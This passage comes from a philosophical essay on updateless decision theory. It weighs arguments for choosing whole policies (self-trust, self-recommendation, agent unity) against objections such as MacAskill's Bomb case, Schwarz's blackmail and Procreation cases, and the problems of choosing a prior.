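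Demski and colleagues argue that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Some actions modify the agent by fixing its response to a later observation. For example, a robot might plan to rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will pay. It could instead pretend to solder, so well that no observer can tell, and then pay anyway. Their assumption of Policy Fairness says that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, so the pretence is as good as the rewiring.

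Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff find UDT 1.1 unsatisfying here because it selects every response in one calculation, so the agent never really has to trust its later decisions. Realistic agents have to do new thinking as situations arise. Their "Vingean Principle" therefore requires results that hold even when the agent can't predict what its later self will do.

UDT 1.0 fits that requirement better, but it can have a good reason to distrust itself. Like the pessimistic agent in the coin game, it may settle for the worse pair of answers, and it would then gain by rewiring itself. To exclude these cases, the paper first assumes Policy Coordination, which says that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. UDT 1.0 then has no motive to modify itself, but the paper concedes that the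 agent trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

Their last result replaces that assumption with five others:

- *Limited Self-Modification.* A self-modifying action changes exactly one response to some other observation, and cannot force further modifications.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Modifying oneself is worth the same as pretending to while already having the response that the modification would force.
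- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0, though it may not know what it will choose.
- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the later response which looks best alone also belongs to the best pair of responses.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* The agent expects at least as much from whichever later response belongs to the best pair as from the best pair it could specify now.

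The proof starts with an agent that considers forcing a later response. Fairness implies that forcing it is worth no more than the best pair of responses the agent can specify now. Faith in the joint choice implies that specifying this pair is worth no more than leaving the later response to be whichever one belongs to the pair. Coordination and self-knowledge imply that UDT 1.0 will choose that response anyway. So some action that involves no modification is at least as good as forcing the later response.

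This agent trusts its later self without foreseeing what that self will choose, but the assumptions are still demanding. Demski and colleagues compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call the limits on self-modification severe and present all their results as sketches.

Premise 2 therefore holds for UDT only under favourable assumptions, but CDT and EDT fail under conditions that are just as favourable. In counterfactual mugging, the agent makes only one choice, so it doesn't have to coordinate with itself, and the predictor responds only to what the agent would do. UDT 1.0 pays there without needing to bind itself, while an updateful agent that believes it is really facing the request doesn't pay.

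### Whether a theory must recommend itself

Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. SMK points out that an agent who follows sophisticated choice, the standard philosophical theory of choice over time, refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging and is still dynamically consistent. The agent foresees that it will refuse, so it never adopts a plan to pay that it would later abandon. It might still pay for a way to commit itself in advance, and SMK suspects that the theory may undermine itself for this reason, but that is a different fault from inconsistency.

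Pettigrew calls a decision theory self-recommending if it permits choosing itself when used to choose a decision theory, and self-undermining if it does not. He argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct. If one were, it would be irrational to use it, as the theory itself implies. But it could never be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory whose verdicts are all true.

Expected utility theory passes this test in Savage's version, where the states of the world don't depend on the act. It picks an option with the highest expected utility in each problem, so no other theory can have a higher average expected utility over the problems the agent might face. Pettigrew finds that many versions of Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which lets a cautious agent give extra weight to bad outcomes, fail the test. He leaves open whether the causal and evidential versions of expected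 utility theory pass. Those are the versions that matter here, because a predictor can make the state depend on which theory the agent adopts.

Many philosophers would deny that a theory is false just because people shouldn't use it. People may do more good when they don't calculate consequences, for example, but few would take this alone to refute utilitarianism. Pettigrew's reply covers theories that are too complicated to apply, since he assumes that anyone who uses a theory picks an option it permits. It is a weaker answer to a causal theorist who says that CDT judges every act correctly and that using it has bad results only because Newcomb's predictor punishes those who use it.

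Paying to bind oneself in one problem also doesn't show that a theory undermines itself overall. Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, imagines a very risk-averse follower of Buchak's theory who will be offered two bets on a tennis match. The bets are equally likely to be on opposite players or on the same one, and each wins £2 or loses £1. The agent declines every bet, and so misses a certain £1 when the bets are on opposite players. But before it knows which pair of offers is coming, it prefers declining everything to every other plan it could carry out, because the possible losses from two bets on the same player worry it more. A causal theorist could hope for a similar defence, but it would be harder to make, because an agent can bind itself for problems with a predictor without changing its other choices, and so gives up nothing elsewhere.

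Pettigrew's lecture refines the test to allow for ties. A theory is strongly self-recommending if every way of picking among the options it permits is permissible by its own standards, and strongly self-undermining if none is. He then asks whether all our theories undermine themselves once states can depend on acts. McNamara, a philosopher at Indiana University, gave a talk in January 2026 titled "Suppositional Decision Theories are Self-undermining". The title appears to cover both CDT and EDT, since each evaluates an act by supposing that the agent performs it.

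Premise 3 would rule out too much if every theory failed the test. UDT passes in Demski and colleagues' results only because they assume fairness, meaning that payoffs depend only on what the agent would do. In a world that rewards agents for containing an updating step, an updateless agent would also rewrite itself. The test favours UDT over its rivals if we restrict it to fair problems, but causal theorists again dispute that restriction.

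### The argument from the unity of the agent

The last argument doesn't mention payoffs or self-modification.

1. An agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose.
2. Decisions with a shared purpose should not work against one another.
3. When an agent updates, its decisions sometimes do work against one another, and following a single policy prevents this.

Premise 1 describes how we pick out agents in nature. The parts of an animal suit one another and serve the same ends. A grazing animal's teeth, for example, suit the plants its gut can digest. We see an agent where many parts fit together in this way. Some philosophers hold that each decision belongs to a separate self or "time slice", so a series of bad results doesn't show that anyone was irrational. Someone who takes this view needs to explain why one person's decisions belong together when those of two strangers don't.

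Premise 2 needs a test for when decisions conflict. One candidate, from economics, is that decisions conflict if some other combination would be better by the standards of at least one decision point and worse by the standards of none. By this test, causal reasoners' decisions conflict in the symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging, where the agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails both refuse to pay, although each would prefer that both paid.

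In Nesov's original game, by contrast, the agent chooses only after tails, so there is no other decision for refusing to conflict with, and refusing is best by the standards of someone who cares only about the tails branch. Premise 3 therefore covers this game only if the agent's purpose includes what happens after heads, and an updateful agent will say that its purpose concerns the real world, where the coin landed tails. A defender of the unity argument can accept this, for example by treating the result of the coin toss as part of what the agent is unsure it cares about. An agent that cares only about the branch it turns out to be in may then refuse, while an agent whose values are settled across both branches should pay. Some updateful behaviour therefore meets the demand for unity, and the argument supports full updatelessness only with a further claim about what agents value.

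### Whether acts and policies answer different questions

All three arguments would be moot if UDT and its rivals did not disagree. The philosopher Will MacAskill has described a "global" version of CDT that evaluates both acts and characters. Under this version, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Cole Wyeth similarly separates a theory of actions from a theory of policies and thinks they belong to different fields. On this view, CDT identifies the best act after the coin lands tails, UDT identifies the policy that was best, and both are correct. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* similarly avoids the conflict by placing cooperation with one's past self outside decision theory.

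Pettigrew worries that self-undermining theories in general leave people with a dilemma, because they must pick between the option the theory requires and the option that follows from a way of choosing the theory would have endorsed. The unity argument is a version of the same objection. If an agent's decisions share a purpose, advice to the agent that has seen tails should serve the purpose behind the whole policy.

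Another reply is that a single decision point contains too little information to determine whether a case could arise. A decision procedure takes the beliefs, values and options at any decision point and returns an action. A decision problem can then be defined as a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a history of the world, perhaps partly by chance. This may involve running the procedure at several decision points, including ones that a predictor only imagines.

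This definition lets us put a theory into a problem and see what happens. If everyone in the smoking lesion problem follows CDT and prefers smoking, everyone smokes, with or without the lesion. Smoking then no longer correlates with cancer, so anyone who still believes in the correlation is mistaken. The transparent boxes problem, by contrast, works with any procedure, because the predictor can always check what the procedure would return on seeing a full box. An agent's beliefs can be coherent in both problems, so we couldn't find this difference by looking only at the decision point.

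It seems unfair to judge a theory by its results in a problem that misinforms the agent. There are at least two ways to say what being well informed requires:

- *Observation calibration.* The agent's probabilities after an observation match the true probabilities given that observation, for the procedure the agent is using. If the observation can't occur with that procedure, the condition demands nothing.
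- *Subjective-state calibration.* The agent's probabilities match the true ones across all the occasions on which the problem consults the procedure with those same beliefs, including imagined occasions.

The transparent-box problem can satisfy observation calibration without changes. Under subjective-state calibration, a predictor may not imagine an agent that is certain the box is full when it may be empty. The imagined agent can know only that the box looks full, and must allow that it might itself be imaginary. An updateful agent may then leave the small box because of how this affects the prediction. Cooper and colleagues develop this approach. Subjective-state calibration also requires a rule like SIA or SSA for beliefs about location. Under this condition, even an imagined case that the predictor ignores can change what the agent must believe, whereas such a case makes no difference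 under observation calibration.

Observation calibration allows the usual problems about predictors without altering the agent's beliefs. If we accept it and judge procedures by their average results, paying in counterfactual mugging is better than refusing, and we can no longer defend the procedure that refuses by claiming that the two theories answer different questions. But the best procedure requires the prior, and a decision point supplies only the agent's present beliefs. Different problems can have different priors, so no single updateless procedure is best in all of them. CDT and EDT don't require the prior, although CDT does require information about what causes what.

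David Lewis rejected a requirement of this kind, holding that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, including those who don't know their own minds well enough to have correct beliefs about what they will do. Someone designing an agent can reply that there is no reason to build in that flaw. But an adviser has to help people who already have it, and even a well-designed agent may start with false beliefs that learning never corrects. The two-questions view is right that a designer and an adviser ask different questions, but it doesn't follow that both answers can guide the same act.

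### Being updateless and acting like it

A policy can match UDT's in a given problem even if the agent that follows it is not updateless. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* calls such a policy "UDT-like" and asks what could lead someone who is not already updateless to adopt one. It finds four possible motivations, which lead to different behaviour:

| Motivation | Can it justify paying without an earlier commitment? | Can it move an orthodox causal reasoner? |
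|---|---|---|
| Committing in advance to follow good policies | no | yes |
| Caring about what happens in other possible worlds | yes | no |
| Suspecting that one is in the predictor's simulation | yes | yes |
| Rejecting every updateful theory | yes | only by giving up CDT |

The argument from commitment starts with an agent that foresees many problems like counterfactual mugging but can't list them all. It therefore commits itself to act in each one as its present self would want. The post calls the result "Son of X", where X is the agent's original theory. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent committed itself, Son of CDT refuses to pay, because the commitment can't have caused the forecast, but Son of EDT may pay, because the commitment is evidence of what the forecast was. The argument gives no reason to pay to an agent that was "born into" the problem and meets the predictor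 before it has committed to anything.

The self-trust argument mainly supports this motivation. It shows that an updateful agent has reason to bind itself while it can, but not that an agent that never bound itself should act as if it had.

*Caring about other worlds.* An agent that values what happens in the heads world has a reason to pay even if it was born into the problem, provided it is confident enough that it landed in the other branch in some world. This argument won't persuade an orthodox causal reasoner, because paying has no causal effect in the heads world. It is also hard to extend to mathematics. If the predictor bets on whether the trillionth digit of π is even, no possible world contains the other answer, and the post describes caring about impossible worlds as nonsensical.

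An agent that might be in the predictor's simulation can pay for the sake of the real agent outside it. The post objects that an exact simulation of a very capable agent would take a lot of computation, and a rough one might behave differently. A predictor could also simulate an agent that thinks in the same way but has different goals. If the real agent wants paperclips and the simulated one wants staplers, neither has a reason to help the other, at least if both reason causally.

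*Rejecting the alternatives.* One could argue for UDT by finding a decisive fault in each updateful theory. According to the post, most of the force of this approach comes from doubts about SIA, SSA and other rules for beliefs about location, which updateful theories need and which can lead to losing bets. The post also warns that going straight to UDT leaves much unsettled, including which prior to use.

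These motivations support different choices exactly when an agent has never had a chance to commit itself, which is also when the arguments for a single policy are weakest. A person can accept UDT's recommendations in most practical cases because commitments are useful, without agreeing that branches ruled out by the evidence still matter.

### One choice and the case for expected utility

Choosing a whole policy at once also weakens one of the usual reasons for maximising expected utility, which is that agents who do otherwise make choices that fit together badly. Pettigrew gives the example of Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. An agent using this rule takes a certain 1 over a gamble that pays 3 if it rains and 0 otherwise. It then takes another certain 1 over a gamble that pays 3 if it stays dry and 0 otherwise. It ends with 2, although the two gambles together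 would have paid 3 in any weather.

An updateless agent that uses Maximin avoids this loss. It compares the four combinations at the start and takes both gambles, because together they guarantee 3. Although it doesn't maximise expected utility, it loses nothing here because it makes only one choice, so it has no other choice that could conflict with it. McClennen gave a similar defence of people who depart from expected utility, using resolute choice.

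One could require consistency among the choices the agent would have made if some policies had been unavailable, but the agent never faces those choices. Pettigrew's test may not help either. A risk-averse agent that chooses a single policy for every problem it might meet will pick the one it ranks highest, so it has no reason to wish it were using another.

An agent with only one choice to make can't justify expected utility by appealing to coherence among its choices. The performance argument can't justify it either, because it assumes that expected utility under the prior is the right measure of that choice. Expected utility may have other support, such as the intuitive appeal of its axioms. The unity argument has a related difficulty, because it rests on the value of agreement among many decisions, while UDT 1.1 secures that agreement by reducing them to one.

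## Objections from single cases

An agent that follows the best policy will sometimes do something plainly bad for it. In counterfactual blackmail, an agent whose policy is to refuse loses an extra $50 million if the researcher releases the virus by mistake. The best-known objection to theories like UDT involves a rare mistake of the same kind, with a much worse result.

### The Bomb case

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019), an agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box it would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and otherwise put nothing in it. She erred once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore planted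 the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never again face a choice that somebody has predicted.

CDT and EDT both recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, and so does UDT if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. Let V be the dollar value the agent puts on its life. The two policies below differ only in what the agent does when it sees a bomb, since any agent will take Left for free when Left is empty.

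| Response to seeing a bomb | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong | Expected cost under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty, no loss | the agent dies | V × 10^−24 |
| Take Right | the agent pays $100 | Left is empty, no loss | just under $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy as long as the agent values its life at less than about 10^26 dollars, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output. For an agent that values its life at $10 million, the policy costs 10^−17 dollars on average. An agent that puts no finite price on its life would choose Right, but it would also have to refuse to cross a road to collect $100, because crossing carries a small risk of death.

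But the agent has to act while looking at the bomb. It knows that Left will kill it and that Right will cost $100. Its choice can't change what is in the box, and no one else is left for it to influence. This seems a decisive reason to take Right. MacAskill finds the advice to take Left much less plausible than even the worst verdicts of CDT and EDT.

### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill derives the verdict from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain which state the world is in and how much utility each action would bring, it should take the action that brings the most, and it doesn't need a theory of expected utility to choose.

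One could object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever is part of its evidence, and that a principle about near-certainty would work just as well. Arithmetic supports the second answer. If an updateful agent gives probability d to Left being harmless, it expects Left to cost (1 − d)V. If V is $10 million, the agent prefers Left only when d is above 99.999 per cent.

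Causal and evidential theorists can both accept the principle, because once the agent knows the state, correlations between act and state no longer affect what EDT recommends. But the principle also implies that the agent should take both transparent boxes when the large one is full, and that the hitchhiker should not pay the driver. The researcher Stuart Armstrong, commenting on MacAskill's essay, cites the hitchhiker case as a reason to doubt the principle.

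Defenders of UDT can say that the principle begs the question. It applies to what the agent is certain of after updating, so it is a special case of updating and then maximising, which they reject. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the essay, would accept a version restricted to agents that are already certain under the prior. UDT easily satisfies that version, because such an agent has nothing left to learn.

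This is a good reply to anyone who uses the principle as a premise. It doesn't answer the case itself, because people can find it absurd to take Left without ever having heard of the principle. Many people also accept one-boxing because of a single case, so a defender of UDT can hardly object to relying on one here.

### Whether it matters that the case is so rare

An agent with a policy of taking Left will almost never see a bomb. Demski compares the critic to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, then complains that betting was irrational. Another commenter on MacAskill's essay compares the critic to someone who calls the passengers on a crashed plane morons for boarding it.

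Both comparisons show that a terrible result doesn't make a policy a bad one. But the gambler has already lost and the passengers can't get off the plane, whereas the agent can still take Right. The second commenter describes a closer comparison, a bet that the loser is free not to pay. A predictor offers a coin toss on which the agent wins $2 or owes $1. Nobody enforces the debt, but the predictor pays only agents that would have paid if they had lost. Paying is worth 50 cents on average under the prior. An agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs never pays and so never wins, which means it forgoes that average gain even at everyday stakes. But the bet has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, so it won't persuade anyone who refuses to pay there.

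The extreme numbers may also distort our reactions. Another commenter imagines a button that gives you $100 and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death. Most people wouldn't press it, although they run larger risks for less every day. This case differs from the original, though, because pressing the button is very unlikely to kill you, while taking Left when you can see the bomb is certain to. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If she errs once in a hundred cases, the average cost is $10 for taking Left and $99 for taking Right. Taking Left seems less crazy in this version, but an agent that does so when it can see the fine still pays $900 more than it has to. So the horror of the bomb explains only part of the reaction to the original case.

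*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) stresses that the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision procedure. A critic can accept this and point out that the dependence failed in this case. If the agent takes Left, the predictor was wrong, and the agent dies in the one case where its policy did not keep the bomb out of the box.

The remaining reply is that agents who accept Guaranteed Payoffs do much worse under the prior, which is true. They pay $100 in nearly every Bomb problem, and as hitchhikers they usually die in the desert. One of MacAskill's readers compares them to people who can't sign contracts because nobody trusts them to keep their word. The critics accept these results but deny that they measure rationality.

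### Situations that reward irrationality

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in 2018 in *On Functional Decision Theory*. According to Schwarz, decision theorists have long held that it is sometimes better to be irrational. In his example, Stormy knows of an indiscretion of Donald's and considers blackmailing him. Refusing to pay would expose her as a blackmailer and disgrace him, so a rational Donald pays. Stormy blackmails him because she can foresee this, and she would leave him alone if he were irrational.

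Schwarz then gives a case with more lopsided stakes, in which you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and you are certain that nothing similar will happen again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

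UDT can also recommend refusing to pay the blackmailer, depending on how often the blackmailer errs. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and people who would pay always receive the threat, so a policy of paying costs $1. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens a fraction e of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 × e on average, so UDT recommends refusing when e is below one in a million.

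Who does better in this example depends on whom we compare. Among people who receive the threat, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse are ruined. Over a lifetime, the refusers may still do better because they receive fewer threats. Schwarz agrees that the lifetime comparison makes sense for an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build. In a later comment, however, he proposes judging a theory of rational choice by its results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about. By that test, selfish followers of CDT generally do better than selfish followers of FDT.

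Schwarz's test gives the Bomb problem as much weight as any other, although an updateless agent almost never meets it. A defender of UDT will say that the test counts disasters that hardly ever happen. Schwarz would answer that how often a situation arises doesn't affect what to do in it. Each test assumes one side's view of whether the prior still matters after the observation, and Schwarz admits that he can't prove his own test is better.

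MacAskill objects that the claim that FDT "gets the most utility" has no single meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that we would all be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in and on what her parent knows. In a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory. Suppose instead that she faces Newcomb's problem after the predictor has died. If he doesn't know what is in the opaque box, he would hope that she one-boxes. If he has looked inside and she has not, he would hope that she takes both boxes.

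The example of the parent is harder to dismiss than the stake example, which is easy to set aside as unfair. The parent's hopes change when he looks in the box, just as an updateful agent's preferences do. Our wishes for someone we love therefore support choosing by the prior only if we go by the wishes we have before we look.

Schwarz questions what "depends" means in the restriction to fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent would do. If evidential dependence counts, EDT will often do better than FDT, but if it doesn't, causal theorists can again call Newcomb's problem unfair. He sees no independent standard by which FDT always wins.

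Demski thinks UDT avoids the vagueness, because "gets the most utility" can mean having the highest expected utility under the agent's own prior. MacAskill objects that this gives the wrong answer if you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus, because he thinks the prior favours avocado. Demski replies that a policy can respond to what you have learned, as it does in the umbrella case. If the prior probability that you prefer avocado is 70 per cent, always choosing avocado gets you your favourite 70 per cent of the time, while choosing whichever you turn out to prefer gets it every time.

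Demski is right about the sandwiches, and UDT does have a precise standard of success. But precision doesn't make the standard neutral, so Schwarz's complaint that FDT is judged by a test made to suit it also applies to UDT.

### How much of the critique reaches UDT

The 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that FDT is too vague to recommend anything, and that the recommendations people draw from it are very implausible. The first objection applies to UDT only in part, but the second applies whenever UDT gives the same verdicts as FDT.

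Much of the vagueness comes from how FDT evaluates options. The agent supposes that its decision function returns an output that it does not return, which is a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz notes that in ordinary mathematical reasoning anything follows from a falsehood, including that the second box contains a round square. An updateless agent that doesn't yet know which policy it will choose can treat each policy as a real possibility. Demski adds that UDT is fully defined for single-player games that can be drawn as a tree of choices and chance events. In these games it picks the strategy with the highest expected value, without the usual requirement that the strategy also be best from each later point onwards. The difficulty comes back if the agent can work out its own choice in advance, because Dai left his "mathematical intuition" unspecified.

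MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when ours does not. Whether the two compute the same function depends on what the sign means in that country. UDT has this problem too when it counts the outputs of copies and simulations, but not when it needs only the probability of a good forecast given the agent's policy.

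Schwarz's Procreation case against FDT also applies to some versions of UDT. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. Schwarz concludes that in this case followers of FDT lead much worse lives than followers of CDT.

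The argument works only if the man ignores his knowledge that he exists. If he updated on it, his existence would no longer be at stake. An updateless agent that treats its father's decision as another output of its own policy will reason as FDT does, while one that counts only physical effects will not. Suppose that a miserable life is worth 1, a happy childless life 10 and never existing 0, and that the man's chance of being born is 99 per cent if the policy is to have children and 1 per cent if it is not. Under the prior, having children is then worth 0.99 and not having them 0.10. Schwarz is right about the people who actually exist. The policy of having children looks good only if we also count the possible people who never exist, and someone who is already alive may not see why he should count them.

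Schwarz suggests that agents could also get the advantages claimed for FDT by caring about different things. Under CDT, Donald should refuse if he is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than give in, and a prisoner should stay silent if she cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own. These agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours. His proposal competes with UDT as an explanation of why it can be good to resist threats and cooperate, but it doesn't help an agent that wants only money decide how to get it.

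### Concern for oneself here and now

Dai himself thinks that one version of Bomb succeeds against UDT, at least when the agent is human. In his comments on MacAskill's essay, he points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, it took Left, and the predictor would normally have put no bomb in the box. A real agent that then sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake, and that its response to a bomb played no part in her prediction. UDT recommends Right in this version, as CDT and EDT do.

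The theories disagree if the simulated agent saw a bomb too. The agent then can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is selfish, she might reason that if she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so the choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will burn her, so she should take Right, however unlikely it is that she is real.

This person has indexical values, meaning that she cares about herself here and now rather than every possible version of herself. UDT cannot represent these values, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world. It would have to rank "centred" histories, which also mark one individual as "me". The simulated agent and the real one belong to the same history, so UDT gives them the same goals. Dai writes that UDT forces an agent "to be altruistic to its copies". The simulated agent therefore takes Left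 to save the real one $100.

Armstrong argues that an agent in this version should take Left because it is almost certainly a simulation. But only an agent that would take Left is almost certainly a simulation, since its real self hardly ever sees a bomb. If an agent would take Right, both it and its simulation see a bomb, and SIA gives it a 1/2 probability of being real. Suppose it cares only about what happens to the real agent and assumes that its other self will take Right. Taking Left would save $100 if it is the simulation and lose V − $100 if it is real, so it prefers Right whenever V is above $200. An agent that expects its other self to take Left has no reason to switch either, because if it is the simulation, taking Right would put a bomb in front of a real agent that will take Left. Caring about one's copies is therefore not enough to lead an updateful agent to the best policy.

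Dai has since written that UDT's recommendations look bizarre to many people because the theory assumes indexical values away. He thinks this helps explain the resistance to paying in counterfactual mugging and the reaction to Bomb. He says the assumption was implicit and not entirely intentional, but he doesn't know how to remove it and keep the properties that make updatelessness attractive. He is also unsure whether indexical values are justified, though humans plausibly have them. He sees no need to build them into an AI.

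One of MacAskill's readers tried to fit such values into UDT by having a selfish person adopt a utility function that counts only the copies of her that see a bomb without having committed themselves beforehand. UDT would then tell her to take Right. Dai found nothing wrong with this but thought she would no longer be selfish in the ordinary sense, since she would now care about a certain class of people instead of herself. The same reader suggested that in simple cases a selfish agent would want to commit to a utility function that adds up the interests of everyone it might turn out to be. Because the simulation has nothing of its own to lose, UDT would then recommend Left, as it usually does.

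A predictor may also be able to forecast someone's choice without simulating her, so there would be no copy for her to be selfish towards. Most people would still take Right. Indexical values can explain this only if they include a preference for the actual world over merely possible ones, which is very close to what updateful theorists already defend.

### Advice about commitments

Some people who reject UDT's verdict on Bomb still find the theory useful as advice about which commitments to make. On this reading, it is wise to commit, before the predictor runs her simulation, to taking Left, but someone who hasn't done so should take Right. MacAskill's distinction between the standard for a right act and the procedure for choosing one fits this reading. In chess the standard of success is checkmate, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out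 too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. UDT might supply such rules without being the standard for a right act.

Nobody then has to believe that burning to death is the better choice for the person in front of the bomb. But UDT no longer gives any guidance to a person who never made a commitment. A reader argued to Dai that even a selfish person would want to commit herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but imagined her answering that she hadn't done so, and that Right was therefore rational for her. He didn't know how to reply, short of showing that such selfish values are mistaken.

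When the agent commits also matters, as it did for Son of CDT and Son of EDT. After the predictor has run the simulation, only an evidential reasoner still has a reason to commit to Left, and it loses that reason when it sees the bomb.

It is also doubtful that a real person should make this commitment. MacAskill argues that the best decision procedure for a person depends on her circumstances and her limited ability to calculate, and will look like a collection of rough rules. "Never take a box with a live bomb in it" is a good candidate. Suppose a person who values her life at $10 million thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that the predictor is a fraud who plants a bomb regardless of the prediction. Under this prior, taking Left costs $1,000 on average, and taking Right costs about $100. Left is the better policy only if the chance of fraud is below one in 100,000, and few people could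 be that confident about a stranger who claims to be almost infallible. With a realistic prior, paying the $100 is therefore the better policy for most people even under UDT.

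## Which prior the policy should be chosen from

A one in 10,000 chance of fraud is enough to change UDT's advice in the Bomb problem, so the advice depends on the prior as much as on the rule for choosing policies. UDT does not supply the prior, so an opponent can call its advice arbitrary. Defenders of a single policy say that an agent that refuses to pay after tails is relying on an accident, the way one coin landed. The opponent can answer that a policy of paying also relies on an accident, namely how much the agent happened to know when it formed its prior.

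If the prior gives heads a probability of h, paying in counterfactual mugging is better when 10,000h is greater than 100(1 − h), or when h is above 1/101 (about 1 per cent). Someone who had watched the coin spin closely might have given heads a lower probability than that. An agent that chose by those beliefs would refuse to pay and would be following UDT just as faithfully. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, notes that the story usually starts after the coin has landed tails, and that whoever applies UDT has to work backwards to a prior in which heads and tails are equally likely.

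### Paying every week

Demski imagines that the predictor comes back every week forever, starting a week after the first payment, and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 in each week in which the agent would have paid after tails.

Under the prior, each week in which the agent would pay adds $4,950 to the value of its policy, so UDT pays every week, forever. Demski assumes that the agent can afford this, values every dollar equally, and discounts later money enough to keep the totals finite. After 100 weeks the agent has paid $10,000, and it knows that it will never get anything back.

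With a fresh coin each week, the agent could expect to see the same policy gain about $495,000 over 100 weeks, from about 50 heads and 50 tails. With a single coin, all the benefits are in a branch that the agent ruled out before it made the first payment.

Demski suspects that many people who would pay at first would begin to feel foolish after a hundred weeks. A defender of UDT can correctly reply that the hundredth payment has the same justification as the first, since the agent has learned nothing about the coin in between. Anyone who is sure about the first payment therefore has a reason to keep paying. But someone who is sure that the hundredth is a waste can use the same argument to doubt the first.

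### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

The predictor could also use a distant binary digit of π, asking for $100 if the digit is 1 and, if it is 0, rewarding agents that would have paid. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has logical uncertainty about it and may reasonably give each value a probability of 1/2. Suppose it then calculates the digit and gets 1. To be updateless about mathematics, it would have to keep choosing by its earlier probabilities, and so pay $100 a week for the sake of a case it has proved impossible.

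No possible world contains that case. With a distant digit this may not matter in practice, because hardly any of the agent's other beliefs depend on it. But suppose the predictor asks what the agent would have done if there were only finitely many prime numbers. An agent that believed this would have to give up a great deal of other mathematics, and it is unclear which altered version of the agent the predictor should consider.

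The agent also needs mathematics to compare policies. If it knows too little, it can't estimate a policy's effects, but if it calculates long enough to make good estimates, it may learn the digit. An ordinary coin doesn't cause this problem, because an agent can think about tosses for as long as it likes without learning how a particular toss landed.

A commenter on Demski's essay would have the agent stay updateless about physics but learn about logic. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. But in the π version, it refuses to pay once it has worked out the digit, even if it would gladly have committed to paying beforehand. Physical and logical information are also hard to separate in some cases. Someone who reads a 1 on a calculator's display makes a physical observation and learns a mathematical fact from it.

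### Why a broad prior gets in the way of learning

The examples so far assume that the agent's prior contains the problem as described and little else. A real agent would first have to learn what sort of world it lives in, so it needs a prior that gives weight to many possibilities. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* explains that an agent that updates on the evidence will almost surely converge on the true hypothesis if its countable set of hypotheses includes it. If the set doesn't include it, the agent's beliefs may stay wrong forever, and the standard theory gives it no way to add a hypothesis later.

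A broad prior is dangerous for an updateless agent for a different reason. Demski describes Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward any visitor whose policy is to behave that way. Suppose that an agent's prior gives Lizard World a probability of w, and that the lizards pay a reward of R to agents that would refuse the predictor's request on Earth. Refusing is then the better policy whenever

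w × R > (1 − w) × $4,950

If w is 1/2, any reward above $4,950 is enough. If w is one in a million, the reward has to exceed about $4.95 billion, but a hypothesis with a reward that large is as easy to state as one with a reward of $10.

An updateful agent would soon see that it lives on Earth and stop giving weight to Lizard World. An updateless agent sees this too, but still gives Lizard World the same weight when choosing its policy. Some broad priors, such as the Solomonoff distribution, assign probability to many strange worlds of this sort. Worlds that reward the opposite behaviour might cancel some of them out, but they aren't guaranteed to balance. Demski concludes that UDT with a broad prior will probably not learn. If so, the claim that UDT "pays in counterfactual mugging" holds only for agents whose priors contain nothing more important that affects the choice.

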